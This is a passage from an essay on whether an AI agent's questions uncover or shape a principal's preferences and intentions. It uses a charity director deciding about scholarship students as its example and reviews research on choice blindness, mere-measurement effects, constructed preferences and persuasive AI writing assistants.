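In *Moral Change or Noise*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) repeated questions closer to the director's. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in, for example, how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. The 404 people in the main analysis took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session, with the details rearranged so people wouldn't recognize them.

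On average, people departed from their own more frequent answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Somebody answering at random would do so only 34% to 38% of the time, because the measure treats whichever answer the person gave more often as the baseline. So even on the hardest comparisons, most people were far from guessing. They were most consistent when nearly all the considerations favoured one patient and less consistent when the considerations conflicted, as they do for the director. People who took longer to answer were slightly less consistent, which is some evidence against the idea that people change their answers out of carelessness.

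Keswani and colleagues point out that only some changes in people's answers deserve respect. Some participants came to rely on fewer considerations as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case an AI should follow their later answers. Or they may have been getting tired, in which case their earlier answers might be better. Researchers can't tell which from the choices alone, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that they also need to ask people for their reasons. Reasons would help, but people also construct those in response to questions.

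### Steady answers

A person can give the same answer each time a question is repeated without having had a view beforehand, because the same wording may bring the same reasons to mind first. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants might have done this. Rewording the question can reveal the problem only if it changes the feature that produced the answer. For example, an agent that tries ten phrasings but mentions tutoring first in all of them hasn't tested the effect of mentioning it first.

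The tests also miss differences in how people understand a question. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and one who takes it to mean "comforting" may each answer consistently. The director might say every time that the charity should "look after" the students, meaning it should help them find other funding, while the agent thinks she means it should pay their fees.

If the director repeats her answer on Friday, that is good evidence that she holds the view then. To find out whether she held it before the agent first asked, the agent would still have to check earlier records, such as the budget.

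## Stable basic values and unsettled specific preferences

The director has never thought about what should happen to the students, but she has cared for years about keeping promises and about children who struggle at school. If those values determine what should happen to the students, she can work out an answer from them, and it will be hers even though she has never stated it. If they don't, she will have to form a new preference when the agent asks.

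### How much people bring to a question

In "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?" (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a range of positions on how fully people's preferences are formed before anyone asks about them. At one end is the philosophy of articulated values, which Schwarz (1994), in *Cognition, Communication, and Survey Measurement*, summarizes as the view that people have well-formed preferences about nearly any topic and can retrieve them from memory and report them. At the other end is the philosophy of basic values, on which people have well-defined values only for a few familiar and important topics and have to construct a preference about anything else when asked. Between these ends Fischhoff placed partial perspectives, on which people have stable views that bear on a problem, but each view covers only part of it.

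On the first view, a researcher who gets different answers when the wording changes should keep improving the question. On the second, the researcher should help people construct a sensible answer, for instance by drawing their attention to relevant facts. Schwarz notes that people usually attribute the first view to economists, some of whom reject it as a caricature, and that the second is dominant in psychology.

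One person can be at different points on this range for different questions. The director has an articulated answer about the end date, because her board agreed on one. She has partial perspectives on the students. She has a view about promises and a view about where money does the most good, but neither settles what she should do when they conflict.

People look for cues when they infer a preference from their values. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, point out that these cues may come from somebody who wants to help them or somebody who wants to sell them something.

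### From a basic value to a stated answer

A person can go wrong at each step in getting from a value to an answer. She has to understand the question, bring the relevant values and facts to mind, apply them to the case, and put the result in the form the questioner wants.

Small features of a question can change what people take it to mean. Schwarz describes a survey that asked people how successful they had been in life, on an 11-point scale that began at "not at all successful". When the points ran from 0 to 10, 34% of people placed themselves below the middle, compared with 13% when the points ran from −5 to +5. People apparently took "not at all successful" to mean outright failure when the scale had negative numbers, and a lack of outstanding achievements when it didn't. The director could similarly take "the scholarship students" to include those the charity has accepted for next year,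 and give a sensible answer to a different question from the one the agent meant.

What she thinks of can depend on what came just before, as in the survey about Communist reporters. According to Schwarz, such effects are largest when most of a person's thoughts occur to her only because something has just prompted them.

The director also needs the facts to apply her values. If she wrongly believes that the students' universities will cover their fees, she may say to stop the payments, even though her values would favour continuing them if she knew the truth.

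The last step can also introduce the part of an answer that looks most precise. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) describes an experiment in which people compared the social seriousness of deaths from 34 causes with a standard loss, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other. On average, people rated a death caused by alcohol at 0.91 times the larger standard and 0.89 times the smaller one, which implies losses of $910,000 and $8,900. Across all 34 causes, the two groups' average multiples correlated at 0.94. People seem to have had a firm sense of which deaths were worse, but no sum of money in mind for any of them.

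*Knowing What You Want* (1988) lists three ways a method of asking can distort the answers of people who don't know what they want. It can confuse them, which adds random error. It can hint at a correct response, which pushes their answers in one direction. It can also suggest that their views are clearer than they are, which leads them to judgements that are too extreme. An agent that offers the director only "pay the fees" and "stop the fees" may get a firm reply from someone who was barely leaning either way.

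### How stable basic values are

Much research on basic values uses Schwartz's theory, which distinguishes ten types of value, including benevolence, universalism, security, achievement and power. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, which draws on two long-running German panel studies, explains that in this theory people share all ten types but rank them differently. Researchers therefore judge whether a person's values have changed by checking whether their ranking has changed.

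Most of the evidence suggests that people's basic values change slowly. Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley (2016) followed nearly 4,000 New Zealand adults for three years and found that those who held a value more strongly than others at the start mostly still did at the end. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* treats life values as stable enough to test survey methods on, because fundamental changes in them take years. But *Value System Stability in the Mass Public* (Ciuk, 2011) notes that newer political science research has found that people's choices between values vary with the situation.

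Both findings can be right. Someone may rank honesty above comfort in every survey and still choose comfort on a particular evening. Panel studies mostly measure values in general terms, so they are good evidence that the director will care about the same things next year, but much weaker evidence that those things will lead her to the same decision about twelve students.

Her ranking might not help much anyway. Schwartz arranges the ten types of value in a circle, with compatible ones close together and conflicting ones far apart. Staying loyal to the students belongs mainly under benevolence, which concerns people one deals with, and helping as many children as possible belongs under universalism, which concerns everyone. The two types are next to each other on the circle, and people who run charities probably rank both highly. A survey could show that her values had not changed in twenty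 years without showing which of these two aims should take priority.

### Building an answer

When a company pollutes a lake, a court may need to put a price on the damage. Economists often estimate it by asking people what they would pay to prevent or repair such harm. Gregory and colleagues argue that people care a great deal about lakes but don't hold those values in dollars. They conclude that people who design such surveys should see themselves as architects building a value they can defend, rather than as archaeologists uncovering one that already exists.

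Gregory and colleagues compare eliciting people's values to designing a building rather than excavating one. There is no existing value for the answer to match, so they judge the procedure by five criteria. It should take account of the many different things people value in a lake, give them little reason to refuse to answer, and leave out considerations that should not count, such as anger at the polluter where the law makes blame irrelevant to the price. It should also separate facts from values, so that nobody needs to understand the chemistry to say what matters. Finally, people should be asked the right question, which in a damages case is how valuable the lake is, not how much a resident could afford to pay for it.

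The procedure they propose comes from decision analysis, and has four steps:

1. Structure the problem. Experts describe the damage, and three to ten small groups of affected people say which aspects of it matter, such as scenery, fishing jobs and genetic diversity.
2. Score and weight. The groups score each aspect from 0 to 100 over a fixed range, for example from no dead fish per acre of beach to the largest number likely, and then say how much each range matters compared with the others.
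3. Add up the weighted scores and convert the total into dollars, using some item whose price is known.
4. Vary the scores and weights to see which of them change the total.

The analyst also checks that the person's answers are consistent. If someone rates one range as twice as important as a second, and the second as four times as important as a third, they should agree that the first is eight times as important as the third.

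Gregory and colleagues knew of no one who had used the procedure to price environmental damage, so they were arguing for a method they had not tested. They also accepted that every method of eliciting values, including theirs, affects those values, but they defended theirs because it leaves a record that others can examine. That is an advantage for the charity, since the treasurer could see which weights led to the director's decision and dispute them.

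But some of the steps involve more than helping people think. Where groups disagree, the analyst may go back and ask whether they would accept small changes that bring their totals closer together. If an agent did this with the director and the treasurer until their figures matched, both might be content with the result, but it would be odd to call it what either had wanted. The criterion about irrelevant considerations is also harder to apply outside a court. No law settles whether the director's embarrassment at breaking a promise should count, so an agent that leaves it out has made part of the decision itself.

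### Preferences that practice uncovers

In 1996, the economist Charles Plott defended a rival view, the discovered preference hypothesis. On his account, people have coherent preferences but have to discover them, much as they discover other facts about their surroundings. Their first choices in an unfamiliar task are impulsive and short-sighted. With practice, feedback and something at stake, they learn to choose what they want, and later they learn to expect sensible choices from other people. This view fits the markets in which preference reversals disappeared, but other views fit them too.

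Itamar Simonson helped supply the evidence that people construct preferences, including the two-pen experiment, but in 2008 he argued that researchers had come to neglect *inherent preferences*. These are lasting dispositions to like some things more than others, including things a person has not yet encountered. For example, someone may choose a medium pillow because the shop also sells a soft one and a firm one, and the middle seems safe. After sleeping on it for a week, she will know whether it suits her, and the other pillows in the shop will no longer affect her preference.

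This is persuasive about pillows, because her neck and sleeping habits largely determine the answer. It may also hold for some moral choices. If cutting the students off would leave the director miserable in the autumn, however the question had been worded, that is a fact about her that the question did not create. But she could not have reported it as a preference when the agent asked. It is closer to what Audi called a disposition, and she might learn of it only after the letters had gone out.

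Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, take a middle position, that people construct preferences when a subject is new to them and develop stable ones with experience. They tested which kinds of experience stabilize preferences by giving 84 undergraduates unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and the number of points a listener earned. At first, one group only read descriptions of the noises and another heard them. A third group made easy choices between noises that differed only in the points they earned, and a fourth made hard choices that involved trade-offs. Everyone then made 45 choices among ten new noises and rated all ten.

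Hoeffler and Ariely counted conflicts, cases in which people had chosen a noise that they later rated below the alternative. They conclude that hard choices made preferences more stable, but their evidence is weak. None of their planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference in total conflicts. Conflicts declined significantly over the 45 choices in every group except the one that had begun with hard choices, as one would expect if its members had already done their learning.

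The result for confidence was clearer. People who began with easy choices felt surer of their later preferences than people who began with hard ones, although they were no more consistent. An agent that starts by asking the director a few obvious questions could therefore make her feel certain about the students without helping her think about them.

In another of Hoeffler and Ariely's experiments, 39 students made 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens, and then rated all the ovens. They grew more confident about how much price, power and capacity mattered to them. The share of choices that conflicted with their final ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. Choosing at random would have produced conflicts about 67% of the time, so their preferences were still not settled.

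Experience can also change what people like. Hoeffler and Ariely give the example of beer: new drinkers tend to enjoy light, sweet kinds and later come to prefer bitter ones. The beginners did like the sweet beer, so "discovery" is an awkward word for this change. Where tastes mature in this way, more practice will produce a steadier answer that wasn't there at the start.

### Objectives that people leave out

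Even people who know what they care about may fail to mention it. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in choosing a school for their MBA, a choice they had already made. The students then saw a master list of 28 objectives, such as "availability of electives" and "geographic location", and ticked those that mattered to them. They matched the ticked objectives to the ones they had written, which separated the objectives they had produced themselves from those they had only recognized.

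The 62 students who completed the task correctly had produced an average of 6.0 of the objectives they ticked and recognized another 7.6. On average, four of their ten highest-ranked objectives were ones they had recognized but not produced. One student in ten had not produced the objective they ranked first, and 71% had not produced at least one of their top five.

Two further studies gave similar results:

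| Decision | People | Produced unaided | Only recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an MBA school | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| The same, with rankings a week later | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Bond and colleagues added the week's delay so that people ranking the objectives would be less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. The proportion who had missed their own top objective rose to 35%. In the internship study, the students were in the middle of choosing an internship and had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through, but they still missed about half of their objectives.

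The same pattern appeared at Seagate, a disc drive maker that was putting together a software business. In the 1990s Keeney interviewed 12 of its executives for about an hour each, prompted them with topics such as customers and shareholders, and let them amend their lists of objectives afterwards. Together they named 39 specific objectives, but on average each named only 14, and just one named more than half. When the managers saw the combined list, they agreed that it represented what the business wanted. An agent working for a board therefore has reason to ask several members for such lists, though a member who agrees with a colleague's objective in a meeting may not have held it before.

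### Revealed or suggested

The master list may have reminded students of objectives they already had or given them new ones. Bond and colleagues doubt that students ticked extra items to look thorough, because the answers were anonymous and students would be unlikely to rate an objective as important if they had ticked it for show.

The internship study offers some support. On a scale from 1 to 9, students rated objectives they had produced at 7.4 on average and those they had recognized at 6.8. They rated mentoring other employees, an invented objective that nobody had listed, at only 2.9. Improving their communication skills, which was on the master list but which only five people had ticked, got 4.7. So they weren't approving whatever they saw. But they had already ticked the recognized objectives as important, and most hadn't ticked communication skills, so part of the gap shows only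 that they agreed with their own ticks, not that they cared about these objectives before they read the list.

Students may have been aware of some objectives but thought them too obvious to list. Schwarz points out that few people would mention taking a shower if asked what they had done today, but most would tick it on a list. They remember the shower but assume it goes without saying. A student might have left out "Compensates me well", one of the internship objectives, for the same reason.

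Past behaviour could help tell these cases apart. If a student ticked "geographic location" and had applied only to schools near her home, the list probably reminded her of something that had already guided her choices. If she had applied all over the country, the list may have given her a new idea. The students had already chosen their schools, so Bond and colleagues could in principle have checked this, but they didn't report doing so.

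### Which prompts help

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, looked for ways to help people identify their objectives without suggesting any to them. They asked 295 students to list their objectives for an internship, and the students listed 6.4 on average. They then gave each student one of six prompts. All but the simplest began with a warning that people usually miss more than half of their significant objectives at first, and that the missing ones matter just as much as the ones they list.

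| Prompt | Objectives added, on average |
|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Warning, then add any more under four headings | 3.56 |

The students rated the added objectives about as highly as their original ones, at 7.23 against 7.28. This is better evidence than the ticks on the master list that the students already had these objectives and had failed to recall them, because in most of these groups nobody had suggested what the missing objectives might be. But it isn't conclusive, because someone who must find nine more objectives may either search her memory harder or make them up. Bond and colleagues accept that people can construct objectives from more general knowledge as well as recall them.

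Seeing examples did not help people list their own objectives. In an experiment with 158 new MBA students, some saw four sample objectives before they began, including the school's reputation, its ranking and the reputation of its teachers. These students later recognized 10.8 objectives on the master list that they had not come up with themselves, compared with 7.9 among students who had no help. The samples seem to have kept them thinking of similar objectives.

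An agent trying to find out what matters to the director about closing the programme should therefore begin with an open question and no examples. It could then warn her that people usually leave out about half of what matters to them, and ask for several more items. Asking "Is there anything else?" resembles the prompt that did worst, though it is probably the most natural follow-up. The agent should show her its own list only at the end, as Bond and colleagues recommend for any ready-made list, and note which items she added after seeing it.

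### When basic values settle the answer

The access premise requires that a principal can report what she intends. Bond and colleagues studied objectives rather than intentions, but people who leave out half of what mattered to them in choosing a school will probably also leave out some of the conditions they attach to a plan. If the director's reply doesn't mention the promise to the students, the agent can't infer that she doesn't care about it. Better prompts may help her report more, but they also make it harder to tell whether she already had an objective or formed it in response to the prompt.

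Even a complete list of her values might not yield an answer. Suppose that only two things matter here, whether the students finish and how much tutoring the charity provides. Following Gregory and colleagues' method, the agent scores each from 0 to 100. Paying the fees scores 100 for the students and 40 for tutoring. Stopping them scores 20 for the students, since a few would find other funding, and 100 for tutoring. If w is the weight that the director gives to the students, and 1 − w the weight she gives to tutoring, the totals are:

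Pay: 100w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 60w

Stop: 20w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 80w

Paying is the better choice when w is greater than 60/140, or about 0.43. The director doesn't need to know the exact value of w to decide. If she is sure only that the full range of outcomes for the students matters at least as much as the full range for tutoring, then w is at least 0.5 and she should pay. Her basic values then determine one answer, which the agent can help her find.

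That answer still depends on the facts. If other funders would step in to support most of the students, so that stopping scored 60 for them, paying would be the better option only when w was above 0.6. A director with a weight of 0.5 should then stop paying the fees, though her values have not changed.

But suppose that, on the original scores, she finds any weight between 0.3 and 0.6 reasonable. Both plans are compatible with what she values. Further questions might narrow the range by reminding her of the promise or making her face the trade-off directly. If the range still includes 0.43, she can settle on a weight or simply choose a plan, and either way she adds something her values did not contain.

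## Whether answering a question reports an intention or forms one

Suppose the director finds that both plans fit her values, and the agent asks, "Do you intend to pay these students until they finish?" The question is literally about her state of mind. Some philosophers think people don't normally answer such questions by examining their minds, and some psychologists think people who try to do so are often wrong.

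### Answering by making up one's mind

Gareth Evans observed in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that if someone asks whether you believe there will be a third world war, you consider the same evidence as you would if they asked whether there will be one. Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) extends the point to intentions. When the agent asks the director whether she intends to pay, she considers whether to pay. Her "yes" states her conclusion, and she knows what she intends because she has just decided it.

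Moran contrasts this with studying oneself from the outside. He borrows from Sartre the example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. If the gambler looks at his record, he will predict that he'll soon gamble again. He may be right, but a prediction doesn't settle what to do. The director could also answer with a prediction, such as "I'll probably pay, I usually give in." The agent would learn something about her, but she still wouldn't have decided whether to pay.

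On Moran's account, the agent may learn nothing from the director's "yes" about what she intended an hour ago. Even if she had an intention then, she may think the matter through again and reach a different conclusion. Nishi Shah and David Velleman suggested in 2005 that someone who wants to know what she already believes should put the question to herself and notice her first inclination, without reasoning about it, since reasoning might change the belief. The agent could likewise ask the director for her first thought. But the director would have one even if she had never considered the students, just as Audi's dinner guest agreed at once that she was talking too loudly.

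### Answering by interpreting oneself

A rival tradition holds that people work out their own attitudes much as they work out other people's. Its best-known evidence comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 paper "Telling More Than We Can Know". In one of their experiments, which Wu (2026) summarizes in *Aligning to Illusions*, people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. Instead, they cited nonexistent differences between the stockings.

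The stockings were identical, so there were no good reasons to find. People may explain their choices better when the options differ. Still, the philosopher Peter Carruthers has built a general theory on evidence of this kind. He thinks people have no direct access to their own decisions and instead interpret what they do, feel and hear themselves say in their heads, using the same abilities they use to understand others. On his view, the director's thought "I'll pay them" is not itself the decision. It leads to action because she takes herself to have decided and wants to do what she has decided.

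Her answer may be new on both accounts, but they differ on whether she could be wrong. If Moran is right and she answers by deciding, her "yes" makes it true that she intends to pay. If Carruthers is right, she might have a moment of sympathy for the students, mistake it for a decision and sincerely report an intention she doesn't have.

### Reasons for choices that people did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which people explained choices they had not made. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had turned down, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 such trials,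 or 13%. Counting every later sign of suspicion raised the figure to no more than 26%. The researchers called the effect *choice blindness*.

Most people then gave reasons. Raters who didn't know about the swaps found these reasons as detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons for real choices. Some fit only the wrong face, as when somebody who had picked a blonde woman said she liked the dark hair. Others fit only the face the person had chosen, as when somebody praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Those people had apparently kept some trace of their actual choice, even though they didn't object to the picture they were holding.

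The stakes of these choices were low, and Johansson and colleagues don't doubt that people can form specific and detailed intentions. But the experiment does weaken one obvious check on a principal's answer, which is to ask for her reasons. Keswani and colleagues recommended asking people for reasons to tell considered answers from careless ones. Giving reasons may help the director think, but her giving them fluently and confidently is poor evidence that they led to her answer, or that she had an answer before the agent asked.

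### Whether the false choice lasts

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues had 40 people choose between the same pairs of faces a second time, now without any swaps. People picked the same face again 93% of the time if they had received the face they chose in the first round, but only 57% of the time if they had received the other one. When they hadn't noticed the swap, this fell to 44%, so they now preferred the rejected face more often than not. The researchers decided at random which choices to swap, so ordinary wavering can't explain the difference between swapped and unswapped pairs.

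Political opinions can change in the same way. For *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked 140 people at Lund University how far they agreed with 12 proposals, such as returning Swedish schools to state control. People answered by marking a line scored from 0 to 100. Software then moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale. When an experimenter went through the answers with them, people corrected 48% of the altered ones and accepted the rest as their own.

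A few minutes later, everyone rated the proposals again. Views on the altered issues had moved about 13 points further towards the false answer than views on the unaltered issues. After a week, the difference was about 5 points. The effect looks larger among the answers people had accepted. Of these, 73% were on the other side of the midpoint minutes later and 41% after a week, compared with 10% to 12% of the answers that people had corrected or that the software had left alone. But people were more likely to correct answers they had given confidently, so their views on the issues where they accepted the false answer were probably weaker to begin with.

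Half the participants only read out each position, while the other half also explained why they held it. Among people who accepted a false answer, those who explained it moved about 10 points further than those who didn't. A second experiment with 232 people replicated these findings. But Strandberg and colleagues cite a study of faces in which the shift had disappeared after a week.

Some preferences can't be changed by a trick. In *Preference Change through Choice* (2012), Johansson, Hall and Chater remark that no psychologist could sway people into preferring a death sentence. The director's view that the charity shouldn't steal is presumably as firm. Her view about the students is easier to change, perhaps even if she settled it in the spring. Suppose the agent misreads an old email and writes, "You decided in April to end these payments. Can you tell me why, so that I can explain it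 to the families?" She might object, but she might also give a reason, and the Lund experiments suggest that giving one would help turn the agent's mistake into her actual view.

### Questions that change what people do

So far the people asking have used deception, but a sincere question about someone's plans can also affect what that person does. In *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior*, Morwitz et al. (1993) found that people asked once whether they intended to buy a car or a personal computer were more likely to buy one afterwards. Asking repeatedly made people with little intention of buying less likely to buy. Both effects were weaker among people who had experience with the product.

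The case for asking would be stronger if the question merely reminded people of plans they had already made. In *The Mere-Measurement Effect*, Morwitz and Fitzsimons tested that explanation against three others: a general question about buying might bring particular brands to mind, bring to mind how people feel about those brands, or make those feelings more extreme. They gave 285 American students information about five Canadian chocolate bars that the students had never tried, asked some of them at various points how likely they were to try a Canadian bar, and then let everyone take one. The question made students more likely to take bars they had come to like and less likely to take bars they had come to dislike. This fits the explanation that the question makes existing feelings easier to recall. Morwitz and Fitzsimons also cite several studies in which consumers seem to have constructed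 an intention only when asked about it.

Other researchers have proposed that answering makes people uncomfortable about acting inconsistently with what they said, or that imagining an action makes it easier to perform later. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, checked these ideas against 116 published tests and found little support for any of them. Their measure of how easily people could recall their attitudes predicted larger effects but explained almost none of the variation between studies. Effects were smaller for actions that were easier to imagine, the reverse of what the theory predicts.

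The size of the effect is also in doubt. In one study that Wood and colleagues describe, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. Average effects are much smaller, and they are smaller still in a more recent review of health research, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020). The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

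| Studies | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues, all 116 tests | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| The same, corrected for publication bias | 0.15 | 0.08 to 0.21 |
| The same, 15 tests that asked only about intentions | 0.12 | −0.04 to 0.28 |
| Miles and colleagues, all 43 trials | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.09 |
| The same, 6 trials with a preregistered plan | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

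Publication bias arises because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they begin, makes it harder to select a favourable result afterwards. The preregistered trials found no effect on average. The largest of the trials compared about 20,000 people in the UK who were sent a questionnaire about bowel cancer screening with about as many who got only the standard letter, and found no effect. In a commentary on why Wood and colleagues' review and an earlier one had reached different conclusions, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) judged that the case for using such questions in public health was limited.

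Questions may often form intentions even though their average effect on behavior in these studies is near zero. That average could hide people whom the question moved in opposite directions, as in Morwitz's research on repeated questions. The studies also count what people did, often months later, so someone who decides to exercise when a researcher asks, but never does, counts as unaffected. The director doesn't have to act on her answer, because the agent writes the letters once she gives it. An intention too weak to have moved her to act can therefore still determine what happens to the students.

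Asking can also make an answer seem to reflect a more settled intention than the person had. A summary on the website MarketingProfs describes research on customers of a French online grocer and on American buyers of cars and computers. The correlation between predicted intentions and later purchases was 58% stronger among people the researchers had surveyed than among similar people they had not. An agent whose principal usually acts as she said she would might infer that its questions accurately detect her intentions, but some of that accuracy would come from the asking itself.

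### Preferences that shift while a person decides

The effort of choosing can change what a person prefers, even if nobody misleads her. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak asked 80 students to rate job features before they knew of any offers. The students then had to choose between two offers, one with higher pay and longer holidays, the other with a shorter commute and a private office. When they rated the features again after choosing, they thought better of what their chosen job offered and less of what the other one did.

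The researchers also described one employer as in a lively part of town and the other as in a dull industrial area. This detail decided most of the choices, and it also changed how much people valued features unrelated to location. People who took the job with the private office and short commute, mostly because of the neighbourhood, came to give more weight to offices and commutes as well. If the agent mentions that the charity promised these students three years of funding, the director may count the promise as a reason to pay and also start to think that extra tutoring was never worth so much.

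In a second experiment, Simon and colleagues told students to delay their decision because one employer might soon have a new owner, and had them rate the features while they waited. Students who later chose the better-paid job had already shifted towards it by then. On a scale where 1 would be the strongest possible support, their ratings favoured it by 0.07 at first, 0.22 during the wait and 0.27 after they chose. Students who chose the other job barely shifted before choosing. So a preference can start to shift before the decision, but the evidence comes from only one of the two groups.

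The shifts don't seem to last long. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007) brought 28 students back after a week and found that their ratings of how desirable the job features were had returned to about where they began. In a second study, with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, three of the four groups' ratings returned within 15 minutes. Ratings of importance recovered less fully. On a scale from 0 to 8, the weight that people gave to the chosen job's weak points fell from 5.7 to 4.6 when they decided, and had risen only to 4.8 a week later. By then they were also giving less weight to its strong points, so importance ratings may have drifted down in general.

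Simon and colleagues stress that the shifts amplified preferences rather than reversing them. People mostly chose the job that their first ratings had slightly favoured, and deciding widened the gap enough for them to feel confident. This is reassuring if the director already leans one way, since her answer will follow that leaning. But she will feel surest at about the moment she answers the agent, so her confidence then is a poor guide to how strongly she will hold the view by the weekend.

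### When an AI supplies the words

Experiments with AI systems have begun to test whether people notice such influences. Wu repeated the card trick with text. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI replies, as raters do in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and explained each choice. Four times per person, the next page showed the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had picked a reply that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus. When shown the other reply, which called Lucifer himself a planet, this person praised it as specific and accurate.

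The conditions made mistakes more likely, because the page didn't show the two replies side by side and the choices were often close. Participants agreed with the labels that earlier raters had given the same pairs only 56% of the time, hardly more than chance, so many of them may have had almost no preference between the replies. Some may also have noticed the swap without objecting, since nine of the people who never objected could describe it afterwards. An agent that reads its principal's instructions back to her wrongly can't rely on her to correct it, even if she sees the error.

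Writing assistants can shift people's views without any false record. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. Those people argued more for that side and moved towards it in a survey afterwards, though most hadn't noticed the slant. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found similar shifts on other social issues in two experiments with 2,582 people. Warning people about the assistant's bias didn't prevent the shift, and suggestions that appeared while people wrote had more influence than similar material presented as a plain list.

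Wu gave people a false record, and the writing assistants gave them slanted text. A plain question from an honest agent contains neither, so these experiments don't show that asking alone would influence the director without her noticing. They are more relevant when a query includes a draft, such as "Shall I tell the families that payments end in August because the programme is closing?" If she edits the draft and approves it, the reasons in her letter originally came from the agent, and she may soon be unable to say which were hers.

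### From preferences to intentions

Most of this evidence concerns which face, job or policy people prefer. An intention is supposed to be harder to change than a preference, since on Bratman's account people normally don't reconsider what they have decided. If the director has already promised the students' fees to the treasurer, how she feels about tutoring on a given afternoon shouldn't change what she intends.

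False feedback can also affect stated intentions. Strandberg's doctoral thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes*, includes research on how it affects voting intentions close to real elections, and Johansson and colleagues describe the influence as strong even a week before a national vote. But voters seldom arrange much else around their choice of party, so what they call an intention may have little of the stability that Bratman describes. The experiments don't test intentions that someone has already based a budget on.

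Evidence about preferences is more relevant when an intention is being formed. A person deciding between the students and the tutoring has to weigh the two, and anything that affects how she weighs them can change her decision, including the wording of the question, the facts it mentions and the order in which her reasons come to mind. The evidence therefore applies to intentions that the agent's question causes her to form.

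An intention formed in this way may outlast the preference that produced it. Simon and colleagues couldn't have observed this, because before measuring the ratings for the last time, they told the students that both employers had moved out of the state, which left the students with no job to look forward to. By Friday the director's preference may be as evenly balanced as it was before the agent wrote to her, but she will still have a plan, and she will have told the treasurer that the students will finish. She will have good reason to keep to that, just as Bratman had good reason to buy the theatre ticket.

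Van Kerckhove, Geuens and Vermeir, in *Intention Superiority as a Mechanism of the Mere Measurement Effect*, offer some direct evidence that intentions persist in this way. They had 179 students rank five unfamiliar chocolate bars. Some students then said how likely they were to try one of the bars, and the others said how they felt about the bars becoming available. Later, all of them named the brand they would like to win. Of those asked about intention, 76% named their top-ranked bar, compared with 57% of those asked about attitude. Among students who first did a reaction-time task, the figures were 82% and 63%. Students asked about intention also recognized their favourite's name faster than the runner-up's. Van Kerckhove and colleagues conclude that an intention keeps its object active in memory and suppresses its closest rival until the person acts.

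Both differences only just reached statistical significance, and the students made their choices within a single session, so it is unclear how long the effect would last outside the laboratory. If the effect holds more generally, asking the director what she intends, rather than how she feels, would make her stick more closely to what she preferred at that moment.

The premise of neutrality, that the way of asking doesn't determine the answer, is safest when the principal has already made a decision and planned around it, provided that the agent doesn't misstate the decision. If she decides only while answering, getting the same answer again later is no evidence that the way of asking had no effect. Suppose one wording leads the director to say on Monday that the students should finish, and the agent asks again on Friday with tutoring mentioned first. She will probably say the same thing,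 because she has now decided. To test the effect of the wording, the agent would have had to vary it before she first answered. It could have shown her both versions of the question together, let her think about them, and only then asked what she intended to do.

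## Errors in predicting what one will want later

On Monday the director decides that the students should finish, partly because she thinks she would feel terrible for months if they dropped out. She hasn't changed her mind by Friday, when the agent acts on her decision and writes to them. But her decision depends on a guess about how she will feel in the autumn, and people often misjudge their later feelings.

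### How bad it will feel, and for how long

Psychologists call a prediction of one's own future feelings an *affective forecast*. Wilson and Gilbert's *Affective Forecasting* divides it into four parts: whether the feeling will be pleasant, which emotions it will involve, how strong it will be and how long it will last. According to Wilson and Gilbert (2005), people seldom mistake a pleasant prospect for an unpleasant one, but they are worse at judging strength and duration and usually overestimate both, a tendency called the *impact bias*.

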